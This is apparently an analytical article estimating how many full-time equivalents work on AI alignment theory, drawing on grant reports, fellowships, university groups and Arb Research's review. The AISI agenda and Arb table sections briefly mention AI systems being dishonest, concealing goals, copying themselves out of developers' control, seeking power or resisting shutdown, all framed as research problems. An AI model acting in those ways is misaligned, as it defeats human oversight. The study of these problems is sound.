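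An experimental project on large models needs computers, engineers, and someone to manage both, and an organization is a convenient way to pay for them. A theorist mostly needs time, which a university or an individual grant can provide. Comparisons between disciplines support the general idea. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024) divides 15 disciplines according to whether their researchers typically work in laboratories, with larger teams, a hierarchy and a reliance on grants. Some of the laboratory disciplines depend significantly more on grants than the others do. *The prestige and status of research fields within mathematics* suggests that funding is probably less important for mathematics than for experimental fields, but it offers this as a reason for studying mathematicians and does not test it.

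The most detailed evidence about how many colleagues a researcher needs comes from Berche, Holovatch and colleagues (2015), in *Academic research groups*, who studied how the quality of research depends on the size of the group. In their model, each member of a group contributes something alone, and each pair of members contributes something more by talking to each other. A group of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so its total strength is

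an + bn(n − 1)/2

where a is the average contribution of a person and b that of a pair. Dividing by n shows that quality per head rises steadily as the group grows. This can't continue forever, because nobody can keep up with an unlimited number of colleagues. Above a certain size, the group breaks up into smaller ones, and quality rises more slowly or levels off.

They looked for this breakpoint in the results of Britain's 2008 Research Assessment Exercise, in which expert panels graded the research of university groups in each discipline. They found it at about 41 people in medical sciences, 25 in physics, which was mostly experimental, and 13 in applied mathematics, which included some theoretical physics. They found no breakpoint in pure mathematics and concluded that it must be four or lower, since the smallest group had four members. The lack of a breakpoint could also mean that every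 group was too small to reach it, but their reading fits the common image of mathematicians working alone for years. Computer science seemed to have three breakpoints, at 11, 33 and 49, and they speculated that this was because the discipline ranges from formal theory to empirical work.

These results support the claim that theorists can manage with fewer colleagues than experimenters, but they also suggest that a theory group can be too small. Much alignment theory resembles applied mathematics or theoretical computer science more than pure mathematics, and some of it is closer to philosophy, where Berche and colleagues found a breakpoint of 19 (for a category that also included theology). In these subjects, a researcher with one or two colleagues does worse work on average than one with ten. According to the model, an additional researcher does the most good in a group between half the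 breakpoint and the breakpoint itself, which for applied mathematics is about 7 to 13 people. All four active theory organizations on McAleese's list are smaller than that, so if the comparison holds, theory would gain more from larger groups than from more small ones. An hour from an isolated theorist may also be worth less than an hour from one with good colleagues, but a total of FTEs counts them equally.

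However, a group in this study means everyone at one university whose work the same disciplinary panel assessed. The need for colleagues therefore doesn't prove that theorists need their own organizations, because a university department can provide those colleagues. The need for equipment is harder to dismiss. Part of Resolution's grant depends on its computing needs, so its founders evidently expect some of their work to require computing resources.

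The lack of a product more obviously reduces the number of companies. Some newer entries on McAleese's list, such as Goodfire and Gray Swan AI, are companies that hope to sell tools or services to people who use AI. An investor would probably not pay for a proof that debate has a safe equilibrium, because anyone could read it for free. Theorists who want to do the research themselves gain little from starting a company, and a charity would mainly help them hire others and receive donations.

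This explains why there are more new organizations in AI security than in theory, but not the difference between theory and evaluations. METR is a nonprofit and UK AISI is part of the government, and neither depends on sales. Donors and governments have funded large organizations without a product when they wanted the work done. The lack of a product also probably doesn't increase the work done outside organizations. British consumers could pay for their own inventions because these were small leisure projects. Someone who wants to spend years on a theory of agency needs a salary, and if nobody will fund an organization to do such work, there may not be much money for individuals either. In that case, N and X would both be small for the same reason.

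Careers in theory also depend less on belonging to a large team. *Are Female Scientists Less Inclined to Publish Alone?* (2021) cites a study of seven Israeli academic institutions in which more theoretical papers were more likely to have a single author, and mathematicians at all seven published alone remarkably often. *Principles of scientific research team formation and evolution* (2014) finds that teams in mathematics are small relative to those in several other fields, and that the number of teams falls steeply as team size increases. A theorist who can earn a reputation alone or in a small team has less reason to found or join an organization.

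Authorship is an imperfect measure of how people work, because fields have different rules about who deserves credit. *The sum of it all* (2016) therefore also counts the people thanked in a paper's acknowledgements. Across all disciplines, this raises the average number of people behind a paper from about 5 to 6.7, and it considerably reduces the differences between disciplines, so a good part of those differences may come from customs about credit. But mathematics has the fewest authors per paper and also the fewest people in the acknowledgements, even among single-author papers, so mathematicians don't seem to be leaving many collaborators off the author list.

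The objection is that mathematicians publish alone much less than they used to. *The Effect of Gender in the Publication Patterns in Mathematics* (2016) reports that only 39% of the publications since 2000 have a single author. *Scienceography* (2012) reports that more than half of the mathematics papers on a large preprint server have one author, against 38% in computer science. Its mathematics figure is probably too high. Scripts extracted the names from the papers' source files and found an average of 1.72 authors in computer science. If 62% of those papers have at least two authors, the average must be at least 1.62, so an average of 1.72 would mean that hardly any had three or more. The scripts must have missed some coauthors in computer science, and presumably in mathematics too.

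Even on the lower figure, about three quarters of recent mathematics papers have at most two authors. Coauthors can also work at different universities, so more collaboration doesn't necessarily mean more organizations. Work in alignment theory also seems to have few authors, since at least six of the ten agent foundations outputs in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* have a single author.

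Still, theorists may work alone because they have nowhere to work together. The former MIRI theorists who joined Resolution had probably wanted colleagues and a salary all along, even if they didn't want to found an organization to get them.

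## How theorists work without founding an organization

Theorists who don't found an organization still need an income, and most want colleagues. They look for these through individual grants, fellowships, universities, and teams inside larger institutions, and one person may use several within a few years. Alexander Turner began with theorems about when AI systems would seek power over their surroundings. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), a charitable fund that makes many small grants to individuals, gave him $30,000 for this work in 2020, another $30,000 in 2021 to formalize the problem of avoiding side effects, and $31,500 in 2022 to supplement a research fellowship at CHAI. According to *April 2023*, the fund's report on the sixteen months to that April (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), it had also approved $220,000 for another year of his research but not yet paid it. *Shallow review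 of technical AI safety, 2025* lists Turner at Google DeepMind.

None of these moves required a new organization. Turner's work also became more experimental. The $220,000 was for interpretability as well as shard theory, an account of how training gives a system its values. The fund also paid $115,411 to a team of five that he led, which studied how to change a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal activity. Anyone who classified Turner as a theorist in 2020 and never updated this would have overestimated the amount of theory by 2023.

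### Individual grants

A researcher on an individual grant receives a stipend, usually for a few months to two years, without becoming the funder's employee. John Wentworth has received several such grants. He studies the natural abstraction hypothesis, roughly the idea that different minds learning about the same world tend to arrive at the same concepts. If it is true, a machine's concept of harm is more likely to match a person's.

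In spring 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave Wentworth $35,000 to develop tools for testing the hypothesis, according to its report *May 2021* (2021). Four of the fund's six managers gave the application the highest possible score. *December 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, describes a second grant of $50,000 for six months of general research. The managers passed this one to a private funder because they thought such open-ended work might go beyond what a charity could pay for. Anyone who added up the LTFF's own payments would therefore miss it. In the same round the fund gave Aysajan Eziz $45,000 to spend nine months as Wentworth's apprentice, so a second person joined the research without either of them needing an employer.

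By 2025 the sums were larger. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommends grants to the technology investor Jaan Tallinn, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) includes these individuals and small groups, most of whom work on agent foundations:

| Recipient | Amount recommended | Charity to receive the money |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | $593,000 | MIRI and Ashgro, half each |
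| John Wentworth | $258,000 | Lightcone Infrastructure |
| AFFINE (two entries) | $244,000 | Ashgro |
| David Lorell | $230,000 | Lightcone Infrastructure |
| James Payor | $202,000 | Good Forever Foundation |
| CORAL | $140,000 | Ashgro |

Tallinn might not have completed every grant on the list, but the fund had already awarded some of the money in advance, including $200,000 to Wentworth. Payor's advance of $210,000 was slightly larger than the final recommendation.

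The charities in the last column act as fiscal sponsors, which means they accept donations for someone else's project, make sure the money serves a charitable purpose, and keep the accounts, often for a fee. Researchers need a sponsor because many donors can give only to charities, or prefer to. According to Granted AI (2026), a directory of funding opportunities, applicants to the 2026 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund must be incorporated organizations. If the same rule applied in 2025, having a sponsor allowed Wentworth and Lorell to apply without incorporating an organization themselves.

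When researchers are sponsored, the same research can be counted as two organizations, one, or none. The fund's table lists Wentworth and Lorell separately under their own names in its "Organization" column, so a count based on that column would give two. Counting the receiving charities instead would give one, Lightcone, which was also to receive money for itself and for two other projects. McAleese gives neither Wentworth nor Lorell a row, so they add nothing to his count of theory organizations.

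The strangest entry is Sam Eisenstat's. MIRI stopped employing its agent foundations team in mid-2024, but a year later it was to receive half of the $593,000 for Eisenstat's research. MIRI could therefore be handling money for agent foundations while its technical work was marked as closed on McAleese's list. This doesn't mean that MIRI had returned to agent foundations, because a fiscal sponsor need not share a researcher's priorities or direct the work. It is also unclear how many people the money would support, since $593,000 could pay one researcher for several years or several researchers for one year.

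Two funders can also support the same researcher. Bergal and colleagues' 2023 report includes a $100,000 LTFF grant to Vanessa Kosoy, who tries to base alignment on learning theory, the mathematics of what a system can learn from data. The grant covered half of her stipend for two years and MIRI paid the other half, so her full stipend was about $100,000 a year. Adding the number of MIRI researchers to the number of LTFF grantees could therefore count her twice.

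Some independent researchers have no host. Adam Shimi finished a doctorate on the theory of distributed computing in 2020 and wanted to move into alignment. In 2021 the Long-Term Future Fund gave him $60,000 for a year, during which he planned to formalize what it means for a system to pursue a goal. Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, advised him for about an hour a week. Shimi hoped to join an organization eventually but had trouble finding a position during the pandemic. Later that year the fund gave him another $17,355 because money was tight. Adam Gleave, the fund manager who assessed the first application, wrote that he usually set a high bar for long periods of independent research because it is hard to be productive in isolation.

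Shared offices partly relieve isolation. They give desks to people with different employers, or none, who can talk over lunch as they would in a university department. The host provides a workspace and company, but no salary or research agenda. A theorist who works at Constellation or the London Initiative for Safe AI might be counted in that office's row on McAleese's list, on a funder's list, on both, or on neither.

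Self-employed researchers also have expenses that an employer would otherwise cover. Oliver Habryka, another of the fund's managers, wrote in the 2023 report that he aimed for pay about 30% below what a researcher could earn in industry. But he thought self-employed people should receive roughly 20–40% more than employees, to cover health insurance, payroll taxes and administration. An organization has these costs too, but they appear elsewhere in its budget. Two theorists who do the same work for the same take-home pay can therefore appear to receive quite different amounts if only one has an employer.

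A list compiled from public records will also miss people who prefer to stay private. Of the 327 grantees in the 2023 report, 52 asked the fund not to publish anything about their grants, and many of the others are listed as "Anonymous". In late 2021 the fund gave $90,000 to one anonymous researcher with a strong record in alignment for six months of independent work. Bergal and colleagues do not say whether the work was theoretical or experimental. If it was theoretical, it amounted to half an FTE, half of what McAleese estimated for Orthogonal.

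### Fellowships

A fellowship brings several researchers together for a fixed period, usually under mentors, and pays them. Alex Altair's Dovetail is the best-documented example in agent foundations. Altair had led a project at AI Safety Camp, where volunteers try out research, and wanted to see whether he should mentor people more regularly. In September 2024 he advertised a paid fellowship, and *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* describes how it went.

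Fourteen people applied. Altair interviewed four and accepted three, and one participant from the earlier project joined them automatically. The four fellows worked with him for three months, and he then extended the fellowship by several more. He rejected some applicants because they lacked the mathematics or were not interested in agent foundations in particular, and others because they were too advanced for him to help. The applicants impressed him, and he wished he had more money to give out.

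The money came from a $60,000 LTFF grant, which Altair received in his personal bank account and reported as his own income for tax purposes. The terms allowed him to keep all of it as salary, but he paid the fellows $25 an hour and had spent about $24,000 on them by mid-February 2025. He also spent $3,840 on a website, graphic design, copy-editing and a series of talks. The LTFF would record this as one grant to one person, although it paid for the research of four others.

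At that wage, $24,000 paid for 960 hours of work, or just over half an FTE if a full-time year has about 1,800 hours. Four people working full-time for three months would have made one FTE, so the fellows worked about half-time on average. Altair let them choose their hours, and they chose fewer than he had budgeted for. Assuming he worked full-time, the five of them amounted to about three FTEs during the fellowship.

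McAleese later put Dovetail at five FTEs. By then Altair was recruiting a new group, so the two figures describe different times and need not agree. But McAleese relied partly on team pages, which list members without showing how many hours they work. Some of Dovetail's members also belonged to other institutions. Dalcy Ku, who wrote several short posts during the fellowship, was an undergraduate at Harvard, and another member was a master's student in applied mathematics at Imperial College London. Counting people can therefore overstate how much work a small organization with part-time researchers does.

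Many of the fellows' hours also went into learning the subject. Altair found that bringing people up to speed took about three months, the full length of the original fellowship. The fellows wrote four explanations of existing research, two posts with small original results, and two that set out new ideas not yet in mathematical form, but no papers. In other programmes of similar length, Altair noted, participants train a small model, run an experiment, and can write up the result whatever it is. Agent foundations has no equivalent, though he also blamed his own inexperience for the lack of papers. An accurate count of researcher-hours would include all 960 hours, even though the fellows did not spend all of them proving theorems.

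Dovetail's founding date is disputable. McAleese puts it at 2022, but Altair wrote in the retrospective in early 2025 that he had only recently named the group and given it a separate identity. He was still working towards making it "an actual org", by which he mainly meant having enough money to employ people full-time for at least a year. By that definition, Dovetail was not yet an organization, even though it had a leader, a research agenda, a website and four paid researchers.

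Altair came closer to that goal within months. Dovetail (2025), an advertisement for the next fellowship, announced a grant from ARIA, the British research funder, to pay for more team members over the following year. Altair and Alfred Harwood would lead roughly four to six people, who could work full-time or half-time at a rate of £36,000 a year. Everyone would start with ten weeks, and some would then stay for a full year. The group had no office. Members would meet online two to five times a week, and those in Britain or the San Francisco Bay Area might also meet in person.

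All the research was to be mathematical. One suggested project concerned a theorem by Jonathan Richens and colleagues, who proved that any agent able to achieve a certain wide range of goals must contain enough information to reconstruct its whole environment. The fellows might look for a more plausible set of goals that led to the same conclusion. Santiago Cifuentes, who became a fellow in November 2025, extended the theorem to agents that behave partly at random and to environments they can only partly observe. He presented the work in a series of talks that *upcoming dovetail fellow talks and discussion* announced as the cohort was finishing. There were now too many speakers for a single day, and the fellows were leaving at different times, so the size of the group depends on which week someone counts it.

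Dovetail's first fellowship, its extension, the larger cohort and that cohort's departure all change the amount of theory being done. Dovetail would still count as one organization throughout, and none of these events would add to the number of new organizations. The same is true of much bigger programmes such as MATS and PIBBSS (now called Principles of Intelligence), which each have the permanent staff of one organization and a stream of temporary fellows.

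The LTFF gave PIBBSS $305,000 in late 2021 for a summer fellowship of 10 to 12 weeks that would introduce people from other disciplines to mentors in AI safety, for example to study connections between evolution and alignment. In June 2022 the fund added $180,200, partly because the programme was taking more fellows than planned. Hubinger, who assessed the first grant, worried that fellows with little background in AI safety might leave the field after the fellowship. If most of them had left, PIBBSS would have contributed a few FTEs of research each summer and almost nothing the rest of the year.

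MATS received $316,000 from the LTFF in June 2022 for an eight-week programme. It started with seven mentors, including Wentworth, and they worked with their scholars in a shared office in Berkeley. By the time of the 2023 report, it had 15 mentors. In its table of grants, the fund describes the aim as increasing the number of "alignment theorists", and the T in MATS stands for theory.

MATS now supports less theory than its name suggests. *Why I funded PIBBSS*, a post by a donor who gave PIBBSS $25,000, estimates that about half of the technical research MATS supports is basic research, but that half includes interpretability and evaluations as well as agent foundations. According to the same post, PIBBSS mainly supports basic research, some of which has a low chance of paying off. Basic research can include speculative experiments as well as theory, so neither programme's total can be used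 as a count of theorists.

Fellows' later work adds more to the field's size than the fellowship itself. Suppose a programme takes 20 fellows for 10 weeks. They contribute 200 weeks of work, or a little under four FTEs. If five of them then work for a year on individual grants, they contribute another five FTEs, more than all 20 did during the programme. A list of organizations would count the programme once and would probably omit the five grantees unless they founded an organization.

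Bergal and colleagues give some evidence that this happens. Many MATS fellows had gone on to receive LTFF grants for their own projects or had carried on with the same mentor. Caleb Parikh, who wrote that part of the report, saw this as a drawback because an internship at an organization leads more naturally to a job with a manager. One fellow, Kaarel Hänni, joined three other people in a MATS project on detecting dishonesty in AI systems, and the LTFF gave the four of them $167,480 to continue it. By 2026 he was on Resolution's Agent Foundations team. Altair is also a former MATS scholar. Both are easy to find because their groups have names, so their cases don't show how many former fellows still do theory alone.

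### Universities

Universities pay professors to do research and mostly let them choose the subject. Outside grants therefore tend to pay for students, staff and equipment rather than the professor's time. A professor may hold the post for decades and a doctoral student stays for several years, but a grant might cover only part of either period.

In 2021, the LTFF offered David Krueger, who had just joined the faculty at Cambridge, up to $200,000 for doctoral students and computers at his new alignment lab. It expected to get up to $120,000 back, because the Survival and Flourishing Fund had agreed that if it also supported Krueger, the first $120,000 would go to the LTFF instead. Counting both grants in full would therefore overstate what the lab received.

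Krueger works mainly on deep learning, and some of the money was for computing. The lab his group was joining had only about two graphics processors per student, which limited their experiments. A theorist starting a similar group could have spent all of the money on students. Gleave gave another reason for funding academic labs, which applies equally to theory. Many doctoral students who wanted to work on safety were in groups that studied something else, and a safety lab would let them work on it without changing careers. He thought its graduates would also save six months to a year they would otherwise spend learning the literature.

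Krueger has a row on McAleese's list, but academics who work on alignment theory are harder to place on it. Coefficient Giving's grant for complexity theory went to the University of Texas at Austin, where Scott Aaronson is a professor. Aaronson was also one of ARC's four research collaborators, whom McAleese evidently did not count. This is reasonable if they contribute only an occasional conversation, but if each spent one day a week on ARC's problems, they would add 0.8 FTEs, a fifth of McAleese's figure for ARC.

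Vincent Conitzer's group is listed with eight FTEs under "Multi-agent alignment". Much of its work might be game theory and therefore count as alignment theory, in which case the usual theory categories could miss these eight FTEs. But eight could instead be too many, because an academic group can work on auctions as well as cooperation between AI systems, and its members have courses to take or teach.

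Funders sometimes try to pay for academics to spend more of their time on alignment. David Reber, a doctoral student at Columbia, received $3,273 from the LTFF in 2021 to study theoretical and empirical extensions of a reinforcement learning agent designed to behave cautiously. Later that year, the fund gave him $20,000 over nine and a half months to free up time for reading about AI safety and finding mentors. It declined to buy him out of his teaching duties, partly because teaching was probably useful at that stage of his career, so he kept his university post and continued to teach while gaining some time for alignment.

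Gleave estimated the size of this effect for a different student, who worked on forecasting AI at Oxford on a stipend of about $21,000 a year. He expected an extra $20,000 a year to buy two to eight more hours of productive work a week, at roughly $50 to $200 an hour. That is 5% to 20% of a 40-hour week. Such a grant increases research hours without adding a researcher or an organization. Because theorists need little besides time, grants like this may be a large part of what funders can do for them at a university.

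Sometimes a charity employs people on an academic's behalf. In 2021 the LTFF gave the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) $250,000 to employ a software developer for a year for Philip Thomas, a computer science professor. The developer was to build a library for Seldonian algorithms, Thomas's framework for safe and fair machine learning. Hubinger liked the framework more than the existing algorithms. The idea behind the project was largely theoretical, but the money paid for an engineer. The grant might appear in a list of BERI's activities as support for a university, and BERI might not appear in a list of university groups at all.

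Alignment theory is also hard to tell apart from other academic theory. AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda on the website of the institute's Alignment Project, lists questions whose answers would help with alignment. Some are explicitly about safety, such as whether one can detect that a system in training has a goal it conceals. Others are general questions that any machine learning researcher might study, such as why certain batch sizes work better than others, what the randomness in stochastic gradient descent (the standard training method) contributes, and why it helps to rescale the signals between a network's layers. The agenda cites many papers on these general questions, and alignment was presumably not the purpose of most of them.

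Under 80,000 Hours' definition of direct effort, a learning theorist who studies batch sizes out of curiosity does not work on alignment. If the same theorist reads AISI's agenda, applies for a grant, and continues with the same proofs, the work becomes direct effort. A measure of alignment theory would then rise by one researcher, although the research had not changed. The increase is meaningful if the grant leads the theorist to choose problems that matter for safety, but an academic count still depends on people's reasons for doing mathematics, which their papers seldom state.

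Alignment theory draws on older research, so a count of investment in the field needs a boundary. Dovetail's advertisement suggested that a fellow might write an explanation of a theorem that A. A. Brudno published in 1983 about the complexity of trajectories in dynamical systems. Brudno was not working on AI alignment, and counting every useful theorem as investment would add thousands of researchers who worked before the field existed. The people worth adding to a list are academics who spend a known part of their time on alignment problems, whatever their department calls them.

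### Teams inside larger institutions

A theorist at a government institute or an AI company has a salary, colleagues and usually no fixed end date, and doesn't have to apply for grants. But on a list of organizations, the whole institution has one row under its main activity, which for UK AISI is evaluations.

UK AISI's alignment team has worked on proofs about scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks too hard for people to judge directly. One result comes from *Prover-Estimator Debate*, by Jonah Brown-Cohen and Geoffrey Irving, then the institute's chief scientist. In this form of debate, one AI system breaks an argument into smaller claims and another estimates how likely each is to be true. According to AISI, such a protocol can guarantee that the systems will be honest in all but a small fraction ε of cases.

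The agenda then sets out what remains to be proved. If ε were one in a thousand and a system made a million decisions, the guarantee would still allow a thousand dishonest ones. In medicine, or when a system could copy itself out of its developer's control, a single one might be too many. AISI therefore asks whether theorists could limit what a system can do in the remaining cases, and whether the error rate will stay at ε once people use the system in new situations. The system could decline to answer when it is unsure, but overseers would then learn less from difficult questions. AISI therefore wants a method that lets systems abstain while limiting how much worse they do than they could have done.

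The guarantee also assumes that training ends close enough to an equilibrium. Resolution's founders want to close this same gap between proof and practice. AISI asks whether learning theory could be used to detect when a model has settled into a local minimum, a solution that small adjustments can't improve even though better ones exist. A related question is whether there is a learning rate, the size of the steps a model takes in training, that guarantees debate will reach an equilibrium where honesty is the best strategy.

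Another part of the agenda draws on the work of Kosoy, the researcher whose stipend the LTFF and MIRI once shared. Some of the existing mathematics of ideal learning concerns agents that no computer could run. AISI asks for a way to describe an agent's hypotheses that still favours simple ones but allows the agent to plan, and theorists to bound its mistakes, in a reasonable amount of computing time. An independent researcher developed this question on individual grants, and it is now part of a government body's research agenda, a connection that a list of organizations would not show.

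UK AISI wrote this agenda for outside researchers as well as its own. The agenda shows that the institute considers theory part of alignment, and it describes the problems in more detail than most theory organizations do, but it doesn't show how many of the institute's employees work on them. Some members of the Alignment Team recently left to found Resolution. Unless the institute has replaced them, it probably has fewer theorists than before, but a count of organizations would still include it as one.

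Google DeepMind is similar but larger. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists seven safety teams there, including one on amplified oversight and the Causal Incentives Working Group. The group uses diagrams of cause and effect to work out what an AI system has an incentive to do. For example, a system that earns rewards for pleasing its users might have an incentive to change what they want. The review also lists Brown-Cohen and Richens among the company's safety researchers. Brown-Cohen co-wrote the debate paper, and Richens was the lead author of the theorem about agents and their environments that Dovetail's fellows later extended.

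The company has therefore produced theory that other theorists build on, but this is difficult to see in the review. The review lists 14 outputs for Google DeepMind, and judging by their titles, most concern experiments on current models or plans for the company's safety work. It lists *Prover-Estimator Debate* separately, under methods that use existing models to help align later ones, next to experiments on whether debate helps people assess controversial claims. That placement is sensible, but a reader looking for theory under Google DeepMind wouldn't find the paper, and the list of methods doesn't show that one of its two authors worked there.

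If three people at Google DeepMind worked full-time on theory, counting them would add a quarter to the 12 FTEs in organizations with a theory label. But they would be only a tenth of the company's safety researchers on McAleese's estimate, so its row would keep its current label.

A team inside a large company can also take up or drop a subject without anyone founding or closing an organization. One of the 14 outputs reports that Google DeepMind's interpretability team was giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a model's internal activity into parts that people can understand, after disappointing results. If Google DeepMind moved researchers into or out of theory, its row on a list of organizations would not change.

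## Counting researcher-hours

If Google DeepMind moved three people from experiments to theory, a count of working time would rise by three for theory and fall by three for experiments. The OECD defines research FTEs as a ratio: the hours that a person or group actually spends on research in a period, usually a calendar year, divided by the normal working hours for that period. If person i spends a fraction sᵢ of a normal year on alignment theory, the field's total is

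H = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ

By convention, no theorist counts as more than one full-time equivalent (FTE), even one who works 60 hours a week or has two jobs.

The OECD recommends collecting a headcount as well. Many people do research as a secondary part of their job, or for only part of the year. Leaving them out would understate the research effort, and counting each as a full-time researcher would overstate it.

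### How to carry out a count

A count of researcher-hours has to specify the subject, the period and the kinds of staff included. The OECD counts technicians and direct support staff as well as researchers. It includes an accountant who works only for one research team, but not a company's general accounts department. It classifies people by task, not job title. Since experiments need more engineers than theory does, theory will make up a larger share of a count of researchers than of a count of all research staff.

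The names then have to come from author lists, grant announcements, fellowship cohorts and university pages, as well as organizations' team pages. *How much technical talent is there?* (2026) instead uses LinkedIn résumés to estimate how many machine-learning researchers work at consulting firms, and adds a multi-day work trial to check what the firms can do. This method suits the paper's aim of finding people who could work on AI safety. It would work less well for counting alignment theorists, because it starts from a list of firms, and a theorist who lives on grants may not keep a résumé online.

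The best method is to ask people how much of their time they spend on the subject. Where nobody has asked, a range shows the uncertainty better than a single number. ARC, for example, had 5 to 5.8 FTEs in August 2025 if its four collaborators each worked there at most one day a week. The OECD suggests checking whether anyone below 0.1 FTE, about 20 working days a year, makes an appreciable contribution. Someone who only joins a monthly call would probably not be counted, which would barely change the total.

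Counting the same researcher twice is a bigger risk. Two institutions may both report a researcher who works for both, and the OECD advises statisticians to count that person as one full-time equivalent if they can. An agency that supplies research staff to others should not report them as its own. By this rule, the developer BERI employed for Philip Thomas should be counted under Thomas's lab.

### Arb Research's estimates

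Nobody has done such a count for alignment theory. The closest is *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, which the consultancy Arb Research produced with funding from Coefficient Giving. Arb sorted the field by research agenda instead of organization. An agenda can span several organizations, and one person can appear under several agendas.

*Methodology*, a page on the review's website, describes how Arb found its material. The reviewers collected preprints with "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract, all papers by about 120 safety researchers, a year of posts from two forums, and other people's lists of links. A language model filtered more than 3,000 links for relevance but made systematic omissions, so the reviewers went through the links again by hand. They then showed a draft to 10 friends in the field and asked 50 technical researchers to look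 quickly at the parts they knew best.

They spent only about two hours on each entry, used only public information, and warned that they were not specialists in most of the subjects. They also wrote that leaving someone out is not strong evidence against that person's relevance. *Methodology* doesn't explain how they estimated FTEs, so their figures may be guesses of the same kind as McAleese's. For theory, they are:

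| Agenda | Aim | FTEs | People named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Formalize agency, goals and concepts | No estimate | 8 |
| Asymptotic guarantees | Prove that a safety method works if it has enough resources | 5–10 | 8 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Describe humans and AI systems in one mathematical theory of agents | 3 | 3 |
| Heuristic explanations | Formalize explanations of neural networks and use them to predict extreme behaviour | 1–10 | 5 |
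| Natural abstractions | Explain how minds form concepts and when they can translate them | 1–10 | 5 |
| Behaviour alignment theory | Prove when powerful systems would seek power or accept shutdown | 1–10 | 6 |
| Other corrigibility | Find out what stops AI systems from accepting correction | 1–10 | 1 |
| Tiling agents | Preserve an agent's goals when it modifies itself | 1–10 | 1 |
| High-actuation spaces | Infer a system's goals without relying on the kind of hardware it uses | 1–10 | 8 |

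The estimates add up to between 14 and 73 FTEs. Both ends are unlikely, since all six guesses would have to be wrong in the same direction. If each 1–10 range were independent and every value in it equally likely, the total would probably lie between 31 and 56. But the same reviewers made all the guesses, so the guesses may well share a bias. The upper halves of some ranges are also hard to believe. Arb names only Abram Demski under tiling agents and only Jeremy Gillen under other corrigibility, and it would probably have named more people if either area had ten working full-time. Arb also lists Demski under agent foundations, but if he accounts for the one FTE at the bottom of the tiling agents range, he has no time left for anything else.

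The total also depends on which agendas count as theory. Arb lists work on many interacting AI systems under a separate heading, and one entry there, with 10 FTEs, consists of game theory and similar formal models. Including it raises the total to 24–83 FTEs. "Guaranteed-safe AI", which aims at systems whose outputs provably meet a formal specification, has another 10–100 FTEs, though some of that is engineering. Including both would bring the total to 34–183.

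The narrower figure leaves out agent foundations, the one agenda without an estimate, but McAleese's list includes it. Of the 12 FTEs at active theory organizations on that list, 6 work on agent foundations at Dovetail and Orthogonal. Adding these 6 to Arb's sum gives 20–79 FTEs, so the number of FTEs working on theory is probably well above 12, though it could be less than double that.

Theory's share may not have risen, because Arb's broader search also found many more people in other areas. The review estimates 100–200 FTEs for reverse engineering, which tries to work out how the parts of a neural network produce its behaviour, and 50–100 for sparse coding, a family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders. It puts the post-training teams at AI companies, which adjust models after their main training, at over 500 in some sense. If we take the highest estimates for theory and the lowest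 for the other three areas, theory has 79 of 729 FTEs, or 11%. In the opposite case it has 20 of 820, or 2%, the same share as on McAleese's list.

Post-training dominates this comparison. Arb's qualification is understandable, since a team that makes a chatbot more agreeable is aligning it only in a weak sense. McAleese tried to exclude such people, whose number alone is close to his total of 604. We could replace them with capability evaluations (at least 100 FTEs) and two more kinds of interpretability, monitoring concepts (50–100) and activation engineering (20–100). Theory would then have 3% to 20% of the FTEs in these six subjects. This still overstates theory's share of the whole field, because Arb covers dozens of other agendas, although some interpretability researchers are probably counted in more than one of these figures.

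The 2025 review covers the year to 30 November 2025, so a 2026 edition, which does not seem to have appeared yet, would be due around the end of this year. It would presumably show more theorists, since Resolution did not exist when Arb made these estimates.

### Where 41 theorists work

The names in the review allow a rough check. The review lists 45 names under the nine theory agendas, not counting two institutions. Demski, Eisenstat, Wentworth and Lorell each appear twice, so there are 41 different people. The table below is this reference's own tally of where they worked in 2025. Arb seldom gives an employer, so the tally relies on publicly known affiliations. It leaves 11 people unassigned because they had no clear host.

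| Host | People | In a body founded in 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI (7) and ARIA (1) | 8 | 8 |
| ARC (5), Dovetail (5) and CORAL (3) | 13 | 0, or 5 if Dovetail dates from 2024 |
| Universities | 4 | 0 |
| Individual grants, with or without a fiscal sponsor | 4 | 0 |
| MIRI | 1 | 0 |
| Unclear | 11 | Unknown |

The four at universities are Michael Cohen, Elliott Thornley, Steve Petersen and Fernando Rosas. The four on individual grants are those whose names appear twice.

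Eight of the 41 therefore worked in a body founded in 2023–2025. The number rises to 19 if all the unclear cases also belong to new bodies, and to 24 if Dovetail is included as well. But counting new theory organizations leaves out all eight, because UK AISI is listed under evaluations and ARIA mainly funds other people's work. Orthogonal, the only new organization with a theory label, doesn't appear in the tally.

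The count of organizations omits UK AISI's theorists, as critics of the inference would expect. But those theorists are the largest group in the tally, and a new organization hired them, so founding organizations did bring people into theory.

We can also convert the 41 people to FTEs. The maximum is 41, since nobody can exceed one FTE. For a low estimate, we assume that everyone at ARC and CORAL and the four people on individual grants worked full-time, which gives 12 FTEs. We add 5 for UK AISI, the bottom of Arb's range for asymptotic guarantees, and 2.5 for Dovetail, assuming its members worked half-time. If the other 17 people contributed only 0.1 FTE each, the total is about 21.

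A range of 21 to 41 FTEs is roughly two to three times the 12 on McAleese's list. It would lower theory's neglectedness score by 0.5 to 1.1 points on 80,000 Hours' scale, a meaningful change but much smaller than the charity's four-point gap.

The same range gives little reason to think that counting organizations understates theory's share. Theory needed 38 FTEs to match the average labour per organization in the rest of McAleese's list, and the 41 people amount to that many only if nearly all of them worked full-time. If half the work in other subjects also happens outside the listed organizations, the required figure doubles to 76 FTEs, close to the top of Arb's range.

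The tally probably misses some theorists. Arb introduces each list as "some names", and the tally omits Cole Wyeth, the lead author of four of the outputs under agent foundations, as well as Scott Garrabrant and James Payor, whose work appears under other agendas. Adding a dozen such people at full time would raise the range to 33–53 FTEs, which makes it more likely that theory passes 38 but still leaves it below 76.

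An updated tally would list Demski, Eisenstat and Gillen under a new organization, Resolution, which was not founded in 2023–2025. If they were already working full-time on theory, their hours would not have changed.

### Accidental results, students and unpaid work

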